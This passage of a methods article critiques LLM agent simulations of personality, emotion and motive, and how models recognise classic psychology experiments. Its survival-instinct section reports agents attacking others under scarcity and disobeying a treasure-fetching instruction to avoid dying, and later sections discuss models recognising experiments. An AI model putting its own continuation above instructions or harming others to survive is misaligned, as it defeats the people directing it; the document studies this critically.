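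This confirms that the prompt reached the model and that the model could apply it to new statements. That is useful as a software check, but it is circular as evidence of personality, because any model that follows instructions well would get the same scores. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* calls such regularities in a model's output "personality expression", to distinguish them from the lasting dispositions that psychologists call personality.

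The stories are slightly better evidence than the test, but "feeling" is also close in meaning to emotional writing. A more demanding experiment would give the same agents a task that neither the prompt nor the stereotype mentions, and predict the result from research on people. Besta's team could drop the psychological claim without making the prompts less useful to a developer who needs better stories.

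## Testing an emotion or motive written into an agent

A personality is supposed to stay fairly stable, whereas an emotion should arise from events, affect behaviour and then fade. Researchers who want emotional agents therefore often go beyond adding a word to a persona and store moods as numbers, tell models to imagine upsetting scenes or alter a model's internal calculations. The risk of a circular finding depends on which method they use.

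### Four ways to make an agent angry

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether anger makes an agent take bigger risks with money. She could make the agent "angry" in four ways:

| Method | Example | What bigger bets could show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | "You are angry." | The word changes this model's bets. | Whether the model only acts out the stereotype of a rash, angry person |
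| Stored variable with a coded rule | Code doubles the stake when "anger" passes 8. | What follows in a group if angry people double their stakes | Whether anger has this effect on anyone |
| Story that never names the emotion | A friend unfairly loses a job. | An upsetting context affects an unrelated task. | Whether the cause is anger or something else in the story |
| Change to the activations | The researcher adds a pattern to the numbers the model computes while reading. | The pattern influences the bets. | Whether the pattern deserves the name "anger" |

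Many systems combine these methods. A program may store anger as a number but turn it back into words before passing it to the model, so the researcher has to trace the emotion from the input to the result.

### ScioMind's emotion factors

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, describe a simulation of political debates in which emotion can affect what an agent does next. Each agent has a set of routines, and each routine has a base priority between 0 and 1. The design multiplies this priority by a factor that depends on the agent's emotion:

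current priority = base priority × factor for the current emotion

Suppose replying to a message has a base priority of 0.4 and reading the news has a base priority of 0.5. If a researcher programs anger to double the priority of replying, an angry agent will reply first. Reporting that anger makes agents answer back would then only restate the rule she programmed. The agent's prompt also names the emotion and includes the instruction "Let your current emotional state drive your tone", so an angry agent has been told to sound angry.

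Yang and colleagues don't claim to have discovered either effect. Their ablations cover the agents' profiles, memory and resistance to persuasion, so they can't show what the emotion factors contribute. Setting every factor to 1 and rerunning the debate would be a simple way to test that.

They do describe as "emergent" a result about personality that their formula largely determines. In simplified form, each agent updates its opinion like this:

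new opinion = (1 − ρ) × (mix of its own and its neighbours' opinions) + ρ × anchor

The anchor is an opinion drawn from the agent's memory, and ρ is how strongly the agent holds on to it. The code gives less open agents a higher ρ. Suppose an agent's anchor is 0 and social influence alone would move its opinion to 0.4. With a ρ of 0.08 the opinion moves to 0.37, and with a ρ of 0.4 only to 0.24. Yang and colleagues report that very open agents with a ρ below 0.1 changed their opinions three to four times as often as less open agents with a ρ above 0.3. Finding the exact ratio required a simulation, but the formula already made the more open agents likely to change their opinions more often, and the comparison selected the agents by ρ.

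The emotions expressed in the debates are more informative. The team simulated reactions to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that legalised abortion across the United States, and compared them with Twitter posts.

| | Simulation | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 33% | 97% |
| Fear | 19% | 78% |
| Anger | 11% | 18% |
| Joy | 24% | 3% |
| No particular emotion | 40% | 0% |

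No rule required such a mild reaction, and the prompt even included an instruction to write opinionated messages. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model supplier's safety policy suppressed strong reactions. But the inputs may also be a cause, because the simulation started with equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral agents, whereas people who post about a court ruling usually care about it. A run with starting opinions closer to those on Twitter would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

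### Sentipolis and its reciprocal ties

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, built on the Smallville design and gave each of 25 agents a lasting emotional state. It consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). After each exchange in a conversation, a model estimates how much both agents' numbers should change. It makes further changes when an agent reflects on its memories. The state also fades, halving every two hours:

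state after t minutes = state now × 2^(−t/120)

A pleasure score of 0.72 would therefore fall to 0.36 after two hours and 0.18 after four if nothing else happened.

The system turns these numbers back into emotion words before they can affect what the agent says. It finds the three closest matches among about 265,000 speech clips that people had labelled with emotions, and a model turns the labels of those clips into a short description for the agent's dialogue prompt. In one example, a shopkeeper called Tom complains to a colleague about a mayoral candidate he dislikes. Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, and the description in his prompt includes "a buoyant surge of happiness".

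The largest improvement was in emotional continuity, or whether an agent's feelings carried over from one exchange to the next, as judged by language models. With GPT-5.2, one judge's average score rose from 2.1 out of 10 without the emotion system to 6.7 with it. The system stores each feeling and puts it back into later prompts, so the higher score confirms that the system works but isn't a discovery about emotion.

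Believability rose by 35 to 85 per cent with GPT-5.2, depending on the judge, but fell by 7 to 26 per cent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models used the same emotion system, so the design alone can't explain the difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model treated the descriptions as instructions to exaggerate.

They also report that the agents "spontaneously develop reciprocal relationships". After each conversation, the system asked both partners how the strength of their relationship had changed. It then measured how similar the two ratings were:

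similarity = 1 − |A's rating − B's rating| ÷ (A's rating + B's rating)

The average was between 0.88 and 0.89 for all six models, counting only pairs in which both ratings reached 0.2. Ratings can be this similar without any reciprocity. If the two ratings were unrelated and spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the average would also be about 0.89. The team would need to shuffle the ratings between pairs to see whether real partners match better than random ones.

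The share of mutual ties is also hard to reconcile with the method. Only 41 to 46 per cent of connected pairs had a tie in both directions. Yet both partners rated each relationship, and the 0.2 threshold removed only about 5 to 10 per cent of ties. If so, at least 80 per cent of the remaining pairs should have been mutual.

Fu and colleagues also report stable groups of agents. The groups are stable partly because the simulation's rules keep a tie in the network once two agents have talked and change only its strength. The run also covered just 12 simulated hours, during which colleagues like Tom and John kept meeting at work.

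The team describes the network structure as "unseen in Generative Agent", the original Smallville system, but its network results cover only agents with emotions. The team also ran agents without emotions to compare conversations, and it could ask those agents the same questions about their relationships. If their ties were as reciprocal and their groups as stable, that would count against the claim that the emotion system produced these patterns.

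### An angry story before a gambling game

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided emotion words in the agent's prompt. They asked a model to imagine a scene that would make it feel an emotion and describe the scene in about 100 words without naming the emotion. In one angry story, a hard-working friend loses a job to someone who has contributed nothing, and the employer makes a sarcastic comment. The researchers then started a new conversation in which the story appeared as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?"

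Next, the agent played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of their large penalties. The other two pay $50 but make money overall. The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones. People have to learn which decks are good, and in an earlier human study, a happy mood helped them improve faster at the start.

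Ho and colleagues tested four models in three kinds of agent. The Query agent received a list of its past results before every choice, the ReAct agent wrote brief reasoning, and the Reflexion agent kept updating a short note on its strategy. Each of the 12 combinations of model and agent played 18 games with an angry story and 18 without.

Over the first 40 rounds, anger didn't significantly change the score in any combination. The researchers also tested each block of 20 rounds and the money earned, which made 48 comparisons in total. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as one would expect by chance.

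This doesn't rule out a small effect. Anger lowered the 40-round score in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the average change across all 12 was about −2 points, equivalent to one worse choice in 40. Separate tests can easily miss an effect of this size. Ho and colleagues calculated that the study could reliably detect an effect on the Reflexion agents only if it changed at least three or four choices out of 20.

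They then looked for effects that depended on the agent or the situation. After choosing badly in the first 20 rounds, a Reflexion agent running on GPT-oss-20b recovered less in the next 20 if it had started with an angry story. After an angry story, a Query agent settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when running on Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.0003), but later when running on GPT-oss-20b.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after finding no general effect, so most of the patterns need a new experiment to confirm them. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is strong enough that luck across a dozen comparisons is unlikely to explain it. But the effect reversed in another model, so it can't support a general claim that anger makes agents rash.

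Ho and colleagues checked the emotion by having the same model that wrote a story rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. They instructed the model to judge the emotion in the text and "not your own emotion". This is a weak check, because a model can recognise the anger it has just written into a story without being in any angry state. They also had models and three people name the emotion in the stories; the models were 96 per cent accurate and the people 95 per cent. These results make it much more likely that the stories conveyed the intended emotions, but they too are about the text.

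The comparison condition was also less neutral than its name suggests, because those agents read no story. Any difference could come from anger, the theme of injustice or the extra passage in the conversation. A calm story of the same length and a story about injustice presented as someone else's experience would help separate these explanations.

Despite these gaps, the study was much less circular than putting "angry" in the prompt and then looking for angry words. The game had no obvious connection to the story, and the researchers could have found that anger changed the score but mostly did not.

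### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text, and leaves the prompt unchanged. A researcher can record the activations while the model reads angry and non-angry texts, work out the typical difference between the two sets, and add that difference, called a direction, to the activations while the model does something else.

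Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, did this with 23 small models. (Their first author is not the Lin who wrote *From Prompts to Constructs*.) They took their directions from people's descriptions of emotional events, then had the models make decisions in games about cooperation, trust and bargaining. They measured the effects in two ways:

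drift = average of |steered choice − normal choice| ÷ range of possible choices

aligned drift = average of d × (steered choice − normal choice) ÷ range of possible choices

Here d is +1 if research on people predicts that the emotion will increase the choice, −1 if it predicts a decrease and 0 if it predicts neither. Suppose a player can return between $0 and $10 to a partner and normally returns $5, but returns $3 when steered towards anger. The drift is 0.2. If research predicts that anger makes people return less, d is −1 and the aligned drift is also 0.2. If the steered player returned $7 instead, the drift would still be 0.2, but the aligned drift would be −0.2.

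The emotion directions changed many choices, but so did a random direction. The table shows three of the models, which reasoned in writing before they chose:

| Model | Drift with emotion directions | Drift with a random direction | Aligned drift with emotion directions | Aligned drift with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.021 | −0.004 |
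| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The size of the drift therefore shows that these models are easy to disturb, but not that emotion in particular disturbs them. The aligned drift is better evidence of an effect specific to emotion. It was small in Llama but well above the random figure, and absent in Gemma. The effects also varied by game. Several models responded to unfair offers much as people do, but in a game about escalating bids they showed no such pattern, or a slight opposite one.

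Lin and colleagues also checked their directions by asking steered Qwen2.5 models to pick a word for their current emotion. They steered one layer at a time, at strengths from 1 to 80. "Anger" became the most likely answer in 14 to 29 of the 88 layers tested, depending on the strength, while "fear" did so in at most 7. The team steered several layers at once in the games, so these results don't apply directly to them, but they give little support for calling the second direction "fear".

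Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into many features. To find emotional features, they gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotion labels, and kept the features that consistently responded to the change. They then raised or lowered these features during reasoning, writing and multi-step tasks.

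Performance often followed an upside-down U, with the best results at moderate settings. Psychologists have found a similar curve for arousal in people, but this one could have a simpler cause. Large changes to the activations of a network that already works well will probably make it worse, whatever the changes represent. The reported gains, such as a 28 per cent higher success rate for agents with raised dominance, also come from comparing the best of several settings with the neutral one, which favours settings that did well by chance.

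Sun and colleagues also tested random features, and performance varied 71 per cent less with these than with the chosen ones. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters, but random features may have less to do with the task. A stricter comparison would use the same procedure to find features for a label unrelated to emotion, such as "formal" or "informal", and steer the model with those.

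Both methods still rely on human labels. Sun and colleagues took their features from the effect of emotion words in a prompt, so steering may reproduce the effect of those words even when the prompt doesn't contain them. Lin and colleagues used descriptions of events, but events that make people angry differ from frightening ones in other ways too. For example, they more often involve another person's unfairness, so an "anger" direction may partly represent blame.

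Calling a direction "anger" also assumes that the pattern a model uses to represent anger in a text would make an agent angry. It may not, just as a historian can understand a furious letter without being furious. The name is more credible if directions derived from different sets of texts have the same effects, if those effects extend to tasks very different from the texts, and if equally strong directions for blame or unpleasantness do not produce them.

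### Energy, death and a survival instinct

Claims about motives raise the same problem, because the rules of a simulation can give agents a reason to act even when no instruction does. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) modelled their world on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Their agents lost energy over time and died when it ran out. They could gather resources, share, reproduce or attack each other. When resources were extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in over 80 per cent of cases.

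Nobody told the agents to survive, but the prompt included energy, death and an attack action. Almost any reader would guess that it described a survival game, and the training data surely contains many such stories and games. Masumori and Ikegami plausibly attribute the behaviour to heuristics from training, but the heuristic might be "play this game to win" instead of "stay alive".

A second experiment provides better evidence because it set survival against an instruction. The agents were told to fetch treasure, and when the route led through deadly poison, the share that complied fell from 100 to 33 per cent. If they had fetched the treasure as often as before, that result would have counted against a survival instinct. However, an agent that dies on the way can't deliver treasure, so avoiding the poison may also have served the task. The evidence would be more convincing if agents refused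 to die even when their death guaranteed success.

Changing the wording can show whether the attacks depend on a word such as "die". It can't rule out that the agents are just playing a game if every version still has a meter that must not reach zero and an action that refills it by harming someone else. A researcher could instead connect the meter to a lamp, so that at zero the lamp goes out and the agent carries on unharmed. If agents attacked just as often to keep the lamp lit, they would seem to be protecting a number on a display, which would be evidence against an instinct for self-preservation.

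### Hot-blooded and cold-blooded children

Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an angry response to a perceived threat, from proactive aggression, a calm way of getting something. *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, 2026; not the Fu who led the work on Sentipolis) used DeepSeek-V3 agents to simulate eight-year-old boys with each type of aggression. The agents reacted to eight situations, such as being hit by a ball while a classmate laughed nearby. A language model rated their behaviour from 0 to 10 without being told which type of boy each agent was simulating.

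The personas already contained many of the answers:

| Agent | In the persona | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex (reactive) | His first thought is almost always "He did it on purpose." | Hostile interpretation: 9.91 |
| Bailey (proactive) | He has almost no affective empathy. | Affective empathy: 0.43 |
| Bailey (proactive) | He does not lash out because he is angry. | Anger: 1.36 |
| David (not aggressive) | He is highly empathetic. | Affective empathy: 9.03 |

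Fu argues that blind rating addresses the "circularity problem", so that the results reflect genuine behaviour and not the instructions in the prompt, but blind rating only stops the rater from favouring the expected answer. The agent still wrote its responses from a persona that described them, so a blind rater will find the hostility that was written into the persona.

The statistics are also easy to misread. Comparing Bailey with David on helpful and caring behaviour gave a Cohen's d of −17.8. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The value is this extreme because runs of the same persona hardly differed. The study had 1,920 runs but only four personas, so its high reliability shows that DeepSeek-V3 follows each persona consistently, but is little evidence of how much children differ.

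Some results were not written into the personas. When Alex had to share out candy, he scored 7.15 for dominance, nearly as high as Bailey's 7.52 and far above David's 1.37. Bailey's persona mentions power and control, but Alex's describes a lonely boy overwhelmed by his feelings. If dominance is meant to mark proactive aggression, this result counts against the claim that the agents reproduced the two types cleanly. Perhaps the word "aggressive" in Alex's persona brought in a wider stereotype.

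Interviews with real people provided another test that the simulation could fail. The agents' responses differed clearly by type in all eight situations, but the human responses did in only five. Fu acknowledges that detailed personas may exaggerate the boundaries between types. So although the clear differences between the agents support the simulation's reliability, they also give reason to doubt its realism.

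A result that would have counted against the theory of aggression itself is harder to identify. If Alex had calmly forgiven Leo, readers would naturally have concluded that DeepSeek-V3 had played the role badly. Fu could make the theory easier to test by giving an agent only the tendency to assume hostile intent, with no mention of anger, revenge or aggression. The theory would predict that this agent retaliates more after the ball hits him but commits no more planned theft, such as taking Leo's unattended pencil case. If the agent stole more but retaliated no more often, that would be evidence against the prediction, at least as a description of the model.

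## Finding out whether the model recognises the experiment

A researcher can remove every trait, emotion and instruction from a prompt and still give away the result she expects. Suppose an agent has to say which of three lines matches a fourth, after five other participants have all given the same, obviously wrong answer. The prompt never mentions conformity, but psychology textbooks describe this setup, which Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s, and report that people followed the group about a third of the time. A model trained on them may give the wrong answer because participants in this experiment often do.

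*The PIMMUR Principles* treats recognition of the experiment as a separate problem from steering instructions, because it depends on what the model knows as well as on what the researcher wrote. One of its examples is Masumori and Ikegami's survival experiment, which models could easily recognise as a version of Sugarscape.

### People who guess the hypothesis

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter hopes to find. These include campus rumours, the recruitment notice and the procedure itself. If students take the same test before and after a treatment, even the least perceptive will realise that the researcher expects a change.

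Orne argued that volunteers want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed. In informal trials with three or four people in each group, he and his colleagues asked people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had first been asked for a favour typically replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In a more formal study, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. But Orne also suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because participants who notice them may overcompensate in trying to be honest.

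However, guessing the hypothesis doesn't always affect the results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Participants may know what the researcher wants but not want to provide it, or not know how to.

Orne's students had to guess the hypothesis from cues, but a model may have read the method, the results and decades of commentary. Training to follow instructions and continue familiar texts could also lead a model to produce the expected result without any wish to help science. Orne could compare participants who had guessed the hypothesis with those who hadn't, but all copies of a model have the same training, so a researcher usually has to vary the task instead.

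Models are easier to question than human participants, though. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" in interviews after an experiment: the participant doesn't want to spoil the study by admitting that she saw through it, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the participant's data. A researcher can ask a fresh copy of the model whether it recognises the experiment without disturbing the experiment itself, although she still has a reason to hope that it doesn't.

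### Asking the model what the experiment is

The PIMMUR auditors gave six recent models the prompts from the studies in their audit and asked what each study was about. Three language models then judged the answers. To count as correct, an answer had to name the social phenomenon and describe how it works. On average, the models identified the aim in 65.2 per cent of cases, but the figure varied greatly by type of study:

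| Type of study | Aim identified |
|---|---|
| Bargaining, such as the ultimatum game | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91.2% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 83.9% |
| Opinion change | 65.6% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 25.0% |
| Crowd movement | 8.3% |

Some of these categories are small, such as open-ended societies and crowd movement, with ten studies each. The overall pattern is still plausible, because the ultimatum game has a standard form and a well-known result, while a simulated town has neither.

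In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o identified the aim in 50.8 per cent of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is likely, but the two figures come from different sets of studies as well as different models. Running the older models on the newer set would show how much of the increase comes from the models.

The wording of the question probably raised both figures. After giving the model the study's instructions, the auditors told it to forget them, recognise the experiment design and "name the social phenomenon that the user is studying on you". This reveals that there is an experiment, and the model may be able to identify it when asked without having noticed it beforehand. A researcher could first ask a more open question, such as "What is this text for?", and should also include some ordinary office tasks to see how often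 the model names an experiment that isn't there.

A model that recognises an experiment unprompted may still behave as it would have anyway. Recognition can explain a result only if the model can identify the experiment, does so during the task, and changes its answers because of it. The auditors' question tests only whether the model can identify the experiment.

There is also evidence that models often fail to reproduce well-known results. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published studies, including Asch's on first impressions and one of Tversky and Kahneman's on framing. They ran these on ten models with four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a detailed life story. The 40 combinations of model and prompt scored between 0.36 and 0.59 on the main measure, which estimates how often agents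 and people support the same conclusion, with 1 meaning always. No combination scored above 0.29 on a second measure, which compares the sizes of effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what unrelated results would produce.

Many of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better. But either these models often failed to recognise famous studies, or recognising them was not enough to reproduce the results. A researcher therefore can't dismiss a finding just because the original experiment is well known. She has to vary how recognisable the experiment is and see whether the result changes.

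### PsyAgentBench

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. It runs each classic experiment in several versions:

- The prompt either names the experiment, for example as a replication of "the Asch conformity experiment", or presents it as a routine task.
- The content is either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines.
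- The agent has no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

Combining these options gives 12 conditions per experiment. Two simple calculations summarise the results:

label gap = effect when named − effect when unnamed

share retained = effect with invented content ÷ effect with textbook content

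A large label gap means that the effect depends on telling the model what the experiment is, while a low share retained suggests that it depends on familiar content. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two experiments that Bose left out of the main results because they did not transfer properly to models.

The table shows four of the experiments, run on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B without a persona. In each row, 0 means no effect.

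| Effect | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B followed the wrong majority in none of the 120 critical trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment and in 83.3 per cent when it did. In the conforming answers, it gave the correct length and then overrode it to follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1 per cent of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

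The result is strong evidence that researchers shouldn't name the experiment, but it doesn't show that recognition distorts studies that leave the name out. If a model recognised Asch's experiment unprompted and conformed for that reason, it should have conformed in the unnamed textbook version too, and none of the three models did. The label may have worked as an instruction instead, since "the Asch conformity experiment" includes the word "conformity".

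Familiar content mattered more for Llama 3.3 70B than for gpt-oss-120B. With the experiment named and the agreeable persona added, Llama conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8 per cent on the invented one, retaining 8 per cent of the effect. This is what one would expect if the model was recalling that particular experiment. In the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 per cent of trials on the textbook task and 85.8 per cent on the invented one, retaining 89 per cent of the effect.

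However, the share a model retains can depend on whether it is given a persona. Without one, gpt-oss-120B retained only 47 per cent. The invented task was also harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10 per cent of the answers wrong with no group present, so the two versions differed in difficulty as well as familiarity.

Anchoring showed the opposite pattern. The label made almost no difference, and the anchor had no effect when the model knew the answer. When asked about an invented quantity, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be sensible, because the anchor was the only information available. By contrast, an anchor partly sways people even when they know something about the answer.

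In the framing experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, both described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The framing effect is how much more often they choose the certain outcome when the description is about lives saved. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was close to zero until the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger with invented content than with the textbook story. If the model had only memorised the textbook percentages, the effect should have been larger with the textbook story. But the model could still have learned that framing changes people's choices and applied this to a new story.

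The disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect in the named conditions, to −0.32 with textbook content and −0.46 with invented content. Perhaps a persona that is comfortable disagreeing does the opposite of what the named experiment predicts, rather like Orne's participants who overcorrect. Bose's design can't test this explanation.

The sunk-cost experiment tested whether past spending on a failing project makes the model more likely to continue it. The effect was at most 0.02 in either direction in all 12 conditions, so naming an experiment does not always produce its textbook result. But the prompts also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which may have made the bias unlikely to appear.

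In a fifth experiment, the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, and it sometimes refused. When the prompt named the textbook version, the refusal rate was 23.8 per cent without a persona, 2.5 per cent with the agreeable persona and 1.9 per cent with the disagreeable one. Bose's program at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. If refusal rates vary this much between conditions, the remaining answers are not comparable, so researchers should report the rate for each condition.

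PsyAgentBench is the work of one researcher, Bose, and only its conformity experiment used more than one model. Each version of the framing experiment used only one story, so the larger framing effect with invented content could be due to that particular story. The personas also share wording with the outcomes. An agent described as "comfortable disagreeing with others" has almost been told not to conform, so Bose treats the persona results as effects of two sentences rather than of agreeableness.

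The most important missing test is a condition that mislabels the task. For example, Bose could have called the line task an anchoring study. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, being told that it was in a psychology experiment might be enough to make it conform. If it stopped conforming, the cause would more likely be the name "Asch" or the word "conformity".

### The naming-game dispute

Recognition is harder to separate from other causes when a result concerns a whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had agents play the naming game, a standard model of how a group can settle on a shared word without a leader. In the main version, each round paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt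 included the results of its last five rounds, but it described a two-player game and never mentioned a larger group.

The groups still agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Flint Ashery and colleagues called this the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. They stressed that they were studying groups of AI agents and not using them as substitutes for people.

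They also found that groups could develop a preference that individual agents had lacked. When Llama 3.1 70B agents chose between Q and M, their first choices were almost evenly split, with 50.8 per cent for M. By the third round, M's share had risen to 56.3 per cent, and groups tended to settle on M. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent returned to M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

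Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have reproduced material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would "converge globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted the final agreement.

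Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the matching word after a success, which makes another match more likely. In the original study, agents repeated a successful letter about 99.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that they could still choose another but hardly ever did.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game and point out that it acts only on individual pairs. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, sticking to a successful letter can make it harder for the whole group to agree.

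They also repeated Barrie and Törnberg's test but ended with a new question, whether the model was playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time, so the earlier predictions of "global" convergence were probably about a pair. Some results also conflict with the advice to repeat what works. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on the weaker letter sometimes switched to the stronger one without outside pressure.

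The reply is convincing about the switching, because textbook knowledge of coordination games would not lead a model to abandon an established agreement for the letter M. It is less convincing when it treats the two-player answers as strong evidence against prior knowledge, because a model can apply the lesson "repeat what works" without knowing that it belongs to a group. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the models may have inferred this strategy from what they had learned, but don't see that as a problem.

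The agreement is therefore weak evidence either way, because it is about equally likely whether the models recognised a coordination game or just responded to the points. The preference for M is better evidence that the models were not recalling a known experiment. But the preference may still come from training in another way, because a model can learn to favour a letter without having read about the naming game.

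Both teams agree that recognition is a serious problem in general. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they avoided the ultimatum game partly because, in informal tests in early 2024, most models stated that they had based their choices on the existing literature. Barrie and Törnberg would prefer a completely new game and doubt that disguising the words or symbols of an old one is enough. They accept that people can have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook solution in coordination games.

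### Why hiding the design can backfire

Hiding the experiment can create a different error. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) gives the full account of the price experiment mentioned in the first section. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products. They varied the price from zero to twice the normal level without telling the model that they had chosen it at random. They also put the same kind of question to about 1,000 Americans.

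People bought less as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases first increased and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. To detect unintended inferences, they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. At higher prices, its answers included higher past and competing prices and a later expiry date.

In a real shop, a high price often does go with such circumstances. But an experiment is meant to change only the price. The problem is that one prompt can stand for two different questions:

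P(purchase | price = $8)

P(purchase | do(price = $8))

The probability of a purchase in situations where the price happens to be $8 usually differs from the probability if someone sets the price to $8 and leaves everything else alone, which is what "do" means. When they differ, no model, however capable, can give both probabilities correctly from the same prompt.

Adding missing details such as age and income to the prompt improved the results but did not solve the problem. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Mentioning the rival's price had led them to give it more weight than real shoppers do.

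Gui and Toubia therefore favour stating the design. Their revised prompt explained that the price was random, gave its range and added that the customer saw only one price and knew nothing of the randomisation. They measured the average error:

average error = average of |simulated share of buyers − real share of buyers|

For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. It also fell in every other model tested, by between 1 per cent and over 60 per cent.

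The improvement is real, but an average error of almost 40 percentage points is still very large. Training the model on the human survey helped much more, reducing the error on new types of product to 0.134 with the design hidden throughout and 0.113 with it stated throughout. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may explain some of the improvement over the original prompt. A prompt that gave the model the expert role without describing the design could test this.

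### When to hide the design and when to state it

Bose's results favour hiding the experiment and Gui and Toubia's favour revealing it, but the two can be partly reconciled. Gui and Toubia revealed how they had chosen the price, but not the hypothesis that purchases should fall as the price rises. The name "Asch conformity experiment" reveals both the experiment and its expected result. A researcher can therefore often describe the randomisation without naming the experiment or stating the hypothesis.

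A researcher should hide the design if her claim is about how an agent behaves on its own. An agent that approves loans won't normally be told that someone is testing it for anchoring, so its behaviour after such a warning isn't what she wants to measure. Invented content helps to disguise the experiment, but she also needs to check what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. She can ask fresh copies of the model to fill in those details in each condition, then hold constant only the ones that change with the treatment. This limits the Coca-Cola problem because the prompt doesn't draw attention to harmless details.

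Telling the model the experiment's design makes more sense when the model is predicting how people will behave, because a human forecaster would also want to know it. Recognising the experiment may even improve the forecast, but it makes success on published studies weaker evidence of forecasting skill. The researcher should test the predictions on human results that the model can't have read, such as those of a new survey.

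She should also compare the effect of the treatment, as well as the answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examined simulations of climate attitudes and behaviour and found that realistic answers were a weak guide to whether the simulated effects were correct. Choosing the prompts that gave the most realistic answers could even make the estimated effects less accurate.

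Neither remedy works well for an agent's own behaviour in an experiment as famous as the ultimatum game, which models recognise almost every time. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which could not have read about later experiments. Using such a model would rule out recall of Asch's results, but the model could still recall older stories about people who follow the crowd.

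## Removing, reversing and rewording the label

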